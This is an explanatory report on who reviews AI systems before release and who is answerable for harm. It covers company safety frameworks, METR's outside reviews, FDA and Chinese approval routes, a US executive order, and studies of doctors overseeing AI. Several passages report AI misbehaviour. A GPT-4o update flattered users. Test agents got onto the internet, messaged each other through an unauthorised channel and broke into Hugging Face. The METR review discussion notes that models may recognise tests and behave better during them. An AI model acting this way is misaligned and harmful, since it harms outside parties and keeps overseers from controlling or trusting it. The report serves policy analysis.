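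Neither law sets a maximum risk or requires a state official to approve a release. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor. A company could therefore conclude that its model is dangerous, publish that conclusion, and release the model anyway if its own framework allows it. The laws take this form partly because the companies wrote their frameworks first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and the EU's rules on frontier models.

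The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its creator's control. A missed heart attack falls far below that threshold. The creator of the model underneath the triage assistant may have tested it thoroughly for help with biological weapons without ever testing it on a patient with jaw pain.

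### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases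 a significantly more capable model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for every final decision on deployment. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but it cannot hold up a decision, and the leadership may decide without it. The leadership it advises also appoints its members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, refers to the same arrangement. It adds that the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

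At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, and applications built on the models go through separate reviews, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). A committee may make better decisions than one executive, but it is harder to get an explanation from a committee. The company's safety rules also call for a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises the rule as requiring approval by an internal governance body before any broad deployment, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that large internal rollouts need the same review once a model reaches certain capability levels. The current edition of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April and has a new governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework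 v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

So insiders decide at all three companies. Anthropic does the most to let other people object. It commits to showing the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also hires an outside reviewer about once a year, who checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

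Thresholds set in advance can change what a company does. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and then concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In tests with requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI also uses other filters. OpenAI's conclusion that these safeguards are sufficient is a judgement about its own model.

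A company can also change its thresholds. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy includes that commitment only in some situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. That may be true, but any competitor could make the same argument. OpenAI's framework likewise allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

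Smaller lapses follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy lists requirements that the company missed in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic found that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The same company broke the rule, judged how serious the breach was and rewrote the rule, though the longer interval may have been sensible because rushing makes tests worse.

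### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's review failed to stop the release of a sycophantic model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff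 had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had not told the testers to look for it and had no automated test for it before release. The company released the update because it gave the favourable test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that it had added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them. The testers were the only independent check on that, and they could only advise. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because it covers only severe harms, and OpenAI had moved persuasion out of it that same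 month.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative. That policy would have given the testers' doubts more weight. But OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, and didn't name the person or committee who would block a future launch.

### When the test itself causes harm

A model can cause harm before its release, but the procedures described so far only address harm that begins afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents got onto the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to testimony reported in *Senate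 Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 700 took part in the break-in.

OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

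OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the gaps it knew about, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message channel or understand its importance.

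OpenAI had also switched off protections that its public products have, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to attack anything. But those protections would also have shielded outsiders from the test. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its framework did not require such safeguards during development unless a model had reached the critical level, and in July no model had. The chief executive had authority over deployment, while on-call staff decided whether a running test was safe enough to continue.

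Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

Because no product had been released, there was no deployer or customer, and most of the rules on AI products did not apply. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The EU's product liability directive covers products already on the market and compensates individuals rather than companies. SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally, but only for catastrophic risks. That leaves general law, and Liu quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks negligence and product-liability claims may be available but expects confusing case law. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. One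 advocacy group has already sued OpenAI.

Ordinary responsibility, though, is easier to assign here than in the triage case, because OpenAI alone built the agents, ran them, chose the safeguards and was supposed to be watching. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore barely arises. OpenAI could not have predicted the particular flaws its agents would find, but it controlled the test conditions, and its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before.

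The problem of many hands reappears inside the company. One team saw the messages, another dismissed an alert, a third repaired the damage, and nobody connected the three. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop. Now, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

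### Inside knowledge and conflict of interest

The argument for self-review is that developers have more access to their models than outsiders do. A developer can test a model with its refusals removed, read its reasoning, and find a fault during training, when it is easiest to correct. Outsiders usually see only what the company gives them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the Hugging Face incident independently, but they worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings of May and June.

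The case against developers reviewing their own products is that the company profits from a release and loses money from a delay, and the people who might object work for it. The GPT-4o decision fits this worry fairly well, since OpenAI gave more weight to signs that users liked the product than to the doubts of the staff who knew it best. The Hugging Face incident fits less well, because there was no launch to protect and OpenAI's account points to poor communication and missing monitors. An independent reviewer who examined only finished products would also have missed it. Astra is evidence against the worry, because OpenAI accepted a costly delay, though it did so within weeks of a public embarrassment.

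The conflict of interest seems to do the most damage where the standard is vague, because a tester's feeling that something is off is much easier to explain away than a failed test whose pass mark was set in writing beforehand. Companies, even those with only a dozen people, can therefore reduce the problem without outside help by fixing thresholds early, giving a reviewer the power to stop a release, and letting that reviewer go directly to the board.

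Publishing a safety framework does not make a developer's review independent, because the company still chooses the thresholds and describes its own compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists isolated test environments with restricted internet access among its security measures. The company published it in May 2026, the same month its agents first got around those restrictions. Publication gives outsiders something to check, but checking it requires access. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence for that conclusion far from adequate.

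## Review before release by outside testers and governments

Outsiders review some AI products too, but few can stop a release. A private evaluator can publish its doubts, but the developer may release the model anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market. Governments have also begun to review frontier models, though in the United States the extent and source of that review's power are disputed.

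### Private evaluators without a veto

METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident, also tests frontier models before their release. In June 2026 it published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access through the interface that customers' software uses, and a little information about the model's abilities. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to find that limit, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

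METR's more thorough reviews have come later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks of the models the company had in July, including Mythos 5. One part concludes that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. It supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from known problems.

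In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR in October Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models, so their reasoning would not carry over to a more capable model.

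Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. One difficulty, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own report, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, so good results prove little. The reviewers also saw examples that the public could not check, because Anthropic had withheld them from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

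At that stage METR had no veto over Anthropic's models. Anthropic could block publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced in mid-October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its right to block publication. It can still require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of model architecture, but METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

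The first results show that access to confidential material lets outside reviewers learn more, but readers have to take more of their findings on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A reviewer with only the company's report would have had trouble reaching the second conclusion. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to keep it from competitors.

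Reviews like these can lead a company to revise its reports, but there is less evidence that they change what it releases. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review in which it anticipated revisions to the report. The reviews with the deepest access covered models that Anthropic was already using or selling, and the test before Mythos 5's release was brief.

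### Who pays the reviewer

An evaluator that depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have, however, given it access to their models and let it use them for free, and a company could withdraw that access from an evaluator it found too harsh.

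Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc points out that no standards exist yet for such work, which makes it matter more who funds it.

Under European device law, a private reviewer can have a veto and still have this problem. Most medical software needs certification from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body. In the best-known failure, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling many of them with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general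 duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, though it had to act if it had evidence of a fault. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for the higher-risk classes of device. If the medical-software firm sells its triage assistant in Europe, its reviewer will be able to refuse certification and will face stricter rules than TÜV Rheinland did, but the firm will still pay it.

### Approval of AI medical devices in the United States

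The FDA also collects fees from medical device manufacturers, but a company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. It is illegal to sell a device without the required authorisation.

Not all medical software needs government review before release. A 2016 statute exempts some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A nurse with ninety seconds per patient can hardly do this with an opaque model, so the triage assistant would probably count as a medical device. It could then reach the market by one of three routes.

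| Route | What the company must show | Typical device |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market | Moderate risk, with an older device to compare |
| De Novo classification | General rules and any special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Low or moderate risk, with no older device to compare |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Highest risk |

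A device authorized through De Novo can serve as the comparison for later devices. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorize Viz.ai software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Other companies could then get similar programs cleared by comparing them with Viz.ai's.

A De Novo review can be demanding. IDx-DR, which the FDA also authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. To meet the pass marks fixed beforehand, it had to detect more than 85% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 91%. This is much stronger evidence than the triage firm's figure of 38 heart attacks out of 40, because the patients were new and there were enough of them to make the percentages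 meaningful.

More than 95% of the devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and only a handful went through the harder process of full premarket approval. The list passed 1,200 devices in mid-2025 and was growing by more than 200 a year, a pace that would bring it to about 1,500 by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology.

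In clearance by similarity, the FDA compares a new product with an older one, so it can miss flaws that both share. Suppose an older triage program misses one in ten heart attacks with unusual symptoms, such as jaw pain, and nobody has measured this. If a firm shows that its new assistant has the same intended use and performs about as well on the usual measures, the FDA may clear it even though it misses these patients too. The firm has to supply results on such patients if the FDA reviewer asks for them, so finding the flaw depends largely on whether the reviewer thinks to ask. Eric Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 126 of 130 AI devices had been evaluated only on past records, according to the FDA's public summaries. Such tests cannot show how nurses or doctors behave when they use the software.

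Recalls offer some evidence of what the review misses. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Recalls are an imperfect measure of faults, since a recall can mean a software patch as well as a withdrawal, and widely used devices get more scrutiny. A device that has not been recalled may also have faults that nobody has noticed, which is quite likely for a triage program because the patients it misses go home. Still, the number of recalls in the first year suggests that more testing before sale would have caught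 some of the faults.

### China's security assessment and filing

China reviews AI services that the public can use, whether or not they use frontier models. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices run the process.

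The provider first tests itself against a detailed standard, which China issued in 2024 and turned into a national standard the following year. The tests are unusually concrete:

- Reviewers inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
- The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Out of at least 1,000 answers, 90% or more must be acceptable.
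- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The last test is sensible because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Officials can then ask for changes and run their own tests. A company that cannot complete the filing cannot lawfully launch the service, so the filing is closer to prior approval than to notification. By late 2025, more than 600 services had completed the process. An app that calls a model already on the register usually needs only a simpler registration with a provincial office.

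The standard covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and, for sensitive uses such as medical information, reliability. But a large share of it deals with political content, including material that threatens the state or its official values, so a foreign buyer can learn little from a high pass rate about whether the model is safe in a hospital. The measures also exclude services that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A triage assistant that only hospital staff can open would probably fall outside them and come under China's medical-device rules instead. The Chinese system does show that a government can review hundreds of AI services against numerical thresholds, at least if it is willing to decide what counts as an acceptable answer.

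### How the US government came to review frontier models

At the start of 2026, the American government had no system for reviewing AI models before their release. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the administration began work on a response.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs national-security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order asks its developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the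 standard and decides which models meet it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both events and quotes OpenAI's explanation that it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

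The order also called for a framework for how the reviews would work. In late July it was still unclear what the process would be, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the framework was final, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

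Some of the contents leaked after a meeting with technology companies the next day. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that cheaper open models would be exempt. The exemption spares small developers a burden, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. If such a model ever became dangerously capable, a review before release would be more useful for it than for a model on a company's own servers.

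More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source companies had largely been left out of the preview. These companies may be exempt from the rules, but they cannot check because they have no access to the text.

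The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share a model with other governments. By then, the administration had added a second voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed it, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The restrictions on Anthropic's models did not last. Its November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 describes that model as generally available, while Mythos 5.2, the version for security and biomedical work, requires an application.

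### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute that often criticises Trump, argues that the government's conduct created such a requirement anyway. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But when officials asked OpenAI to limit its own release, the company had just seen the government take a competitor's models away from the public, and it then waited for permission to expand the release. In the institute's view, complying with a request is no longer voluntary if companies expect punishment for refusing.

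This argument is incomplete, because the order of events doesn't show why OpenAI agreed. It may have shared the officials' concern about hacking, or a limited launch may have done it little harm. No company is known to have suffered for refusing a review, either. Still, any developer deciding whether to cooperate would have to consider what happened to Anthropic, and Altman's message suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to launch openly. For the largest companies, the arrangement probably works much like a licence. But it lacks protections that make a licence tolerable to applicants, such as the published criteria, written reasons and appeal that a device company gets when the FDA turns it down.

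The case for some government review rests on security. A model that finds software flaws much faster than people do can help criminals attack hospitals and banks. Early access for trusted partners gives defenders time to repair their systems first. Intelligence agencies also know about threats and weaknesses that they cannot share with an AI company, so a developer's own tests may miss the most important ones. The Center for American Progress accepts part of this argument, writing that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, under conditions that include disclosure and court review.

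Critics object first to the secrecy. Some of it is hard to avoid, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. The Center warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The case is hypothetical, but nothing in the public rules would prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes two remedies that would keep the test classified. Government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers would check the assessments, and the federal standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners.

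The legal basis is also weak. Congress has passed no law giving the president power over the release of AI models, and the order does not claim such a power. Export-control law gives the Commerce Department wide authority over what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, but it contains no safety standard for products sold in the United States. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company could still raise constitutional objections, and the Center thinks there may be grounds for suspicion in Anthropic's case, because the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department.

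Some people complain that review before release takes too long, and others that it is too short. Developers dislike delay when rivals release new models every few weeks, and security researchers lose time when they cannot use the best tools. OpenAI's twelve days were short compared with FDA clearance, which typically takes several months. Yet 30 days may be too little for a serious review. METR could not establish the limits of Mythos 5 with a brief test, and its most informative findings about Anthropic's models took months and required access to internal data. The Federation admits that its proposed outside assessors would add time and cost, but it considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure premises and suitable staff.

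Congress may set some of the rules for review before release. By the end of the summer, its members had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and in October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the draft would make it extremely hard for the executive to block a dangerous model. The draft would also override much state law. The dispute is partly about whether it is worse for a president to stop a safe model for political reasons or to be unable to stop a dangerous one in time.

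The federal test measures hacking, and METR studies loss of control and automated research. That leaves the medical-device reviewer as the only outsider likely to ask how the triage assistant handles jaw pain.

### Whether approval relieves the creator

If the FDA reviewed the assistant and allowed it onto the market, the woman may still be able to sue the medical-software firm, depending largely on which review route the firm took.

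A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this law to a balloon catheter that had full premarket approval and had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The court held, by eight votes to one, that the approval imposed federal requirements on that specific device and that a state jury's finding of negligence or defective design would impose an additional one, so Riegel's claims failed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' right to compensation.

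Clearance by similarity generally gives no such protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker lead, the court found that the 510(k) process examined equivalence rather than safety. According to the opinion, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) application, compared with 1,200 on a full approval. The law on De Novo devices is less settled.

Since nearly all AI devices are cleared through 510(k), few of their makers can rely on *Riegel*. The woman could sue the triage firm for inadequate testing even though the FDA had cleared the product. If the product had full approval, she would need to show that the firm broke a federal requirement, for instance by shipping a version the FDA had never authorised, though the agency can approve some planned changes in advance. She could still sue the hospital over staffing or the nurse's conduct, so full approval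 would tend to move the dispute from the maker to the deployer. That shift is easier to defend when the FDA has seen good trials than when it has compared one program with another, and the two rulings roughly follow that difference.

In the EU, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product under the product liability directive even if a notified body certified it. The manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect exists because the law required the product to be made that way.

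Approval of a frontier model protects its developer even less. *Riegel* depended on a clause that Congress wrote into the device statute, and Executive Order 14409 cannot supply one. OpenAI could tell a jury that officials had examined GPT-5.6 before its broad release, and the jury might accept that as some evidence of reasonable care, but the plaintiff's lawyer could answer that the officials had tested for something else. An outside review can also hurt the company that invited it. If a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring led to harm, METR's published doubts would help show that the company had been warned.

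## People who oversee a deployed system

When the triage assistant proposes a wrong urgency level, the nurse using it can correct the error, but the medical-software firm's testers and the FDA's reviewers cannot. Legislators rely heavily on people like her to catch what testing missed, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for every high-risk system. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people catch such errors, and the results are mostly discouraging.

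### What an overseer needs

An overseer watches a system in use, notices when an output is wrong or doesn't fit the case, and corrects it, overrides it or stops the system. Engineers say a person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they intervene. The nurse is in the loop, because no urgency level takes effect until she accepts it.

To recognize that the patient's aching jaw was a sign of a heart attack, she would have needed to know that the assistant is weak on such cases, which only the firm could tell her. She would also have needed the training to suspect a heart attack herself, and the time to notice that the patient was pale and sweating, which the assistant could not see. She would have needed the authority to move the patient up the queue without having to justify it to a supervisor focused on speed. And if the assistant had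 started giving wrong assessments for every patient, she would have needed a way to switch it off and a paper procedure to use instead, because few people will press a stop button that halts the whole department.

### How the AI Act divides the duty

The Act divides the duty of oversight between the firm and the hospital, since each controls only part of what the nurse needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (here the firm) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The firm can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the hospital) to carry out, or both. For example, the software could ask for the nurse's own urgency level before showing its proposal, or the firm's instructions could tell hospitals to have a second nurse check every patient with jaw pain.

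The system's design must let overseers understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. For some biometric identification systems, the deployer also may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive that rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

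Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. But it only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency, and a nurse who is aware of it can still accept the wrong level.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. "Support" presumably includes enough time to do the job, but a hospital with a tight budget could read it more narrowly.

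IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that this is enough. A chart can identify the overseer without showing whether that person has ever overridden the system.

The Act is also unclear about the standard an overseer should apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a recruiter who oversees software that ranks job applicants. The provider will have tested the software against a statistical measure of fairness, but the recruiter has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, which means applying EU discrimination law. Courts have applied that law case by case and relied less on statistics. A recruiter may therefore have to reject a ranking that passed all the provider's tests, on grounds that a lawyer would find difficult to state in advance. This uncertainty also makes it harder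 to show afterwards that automation bias distorted a decision, because nobody can be certain what the unbiased decision would have been.

### Green's critique

Both articles assume that a competent and well-supported person will catch a fair share of the errors. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to front-line staff.

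Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review that justification. The AI Act requires less. Providers must design systems for effective oversight, but Article 14 does not expressly require an experiment to test how real overseers handle real errors.

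Much of Green's evidence came from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Newer experiments test professionals who use language models, including some who were taught about the models' weaknesses.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Studies of whether doctors catch an AI product's mistakes usually give them advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists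 dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training people to evaluate a system's output does not always stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of a model's output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received clean advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three cases with flawed advice may have been about twice as large,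 since the other three came with sound advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed AI advice is worse than no AI advice. A hospital also probably wouldn't buy a product that is wrong half the time. But a hospital that relies on a short course to meet Article 26's training requirement should not expect the course to protect its patients.

Another remedy is to show overseers the reasons for a recommendation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a tool that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the tool's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to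 wrong ones.

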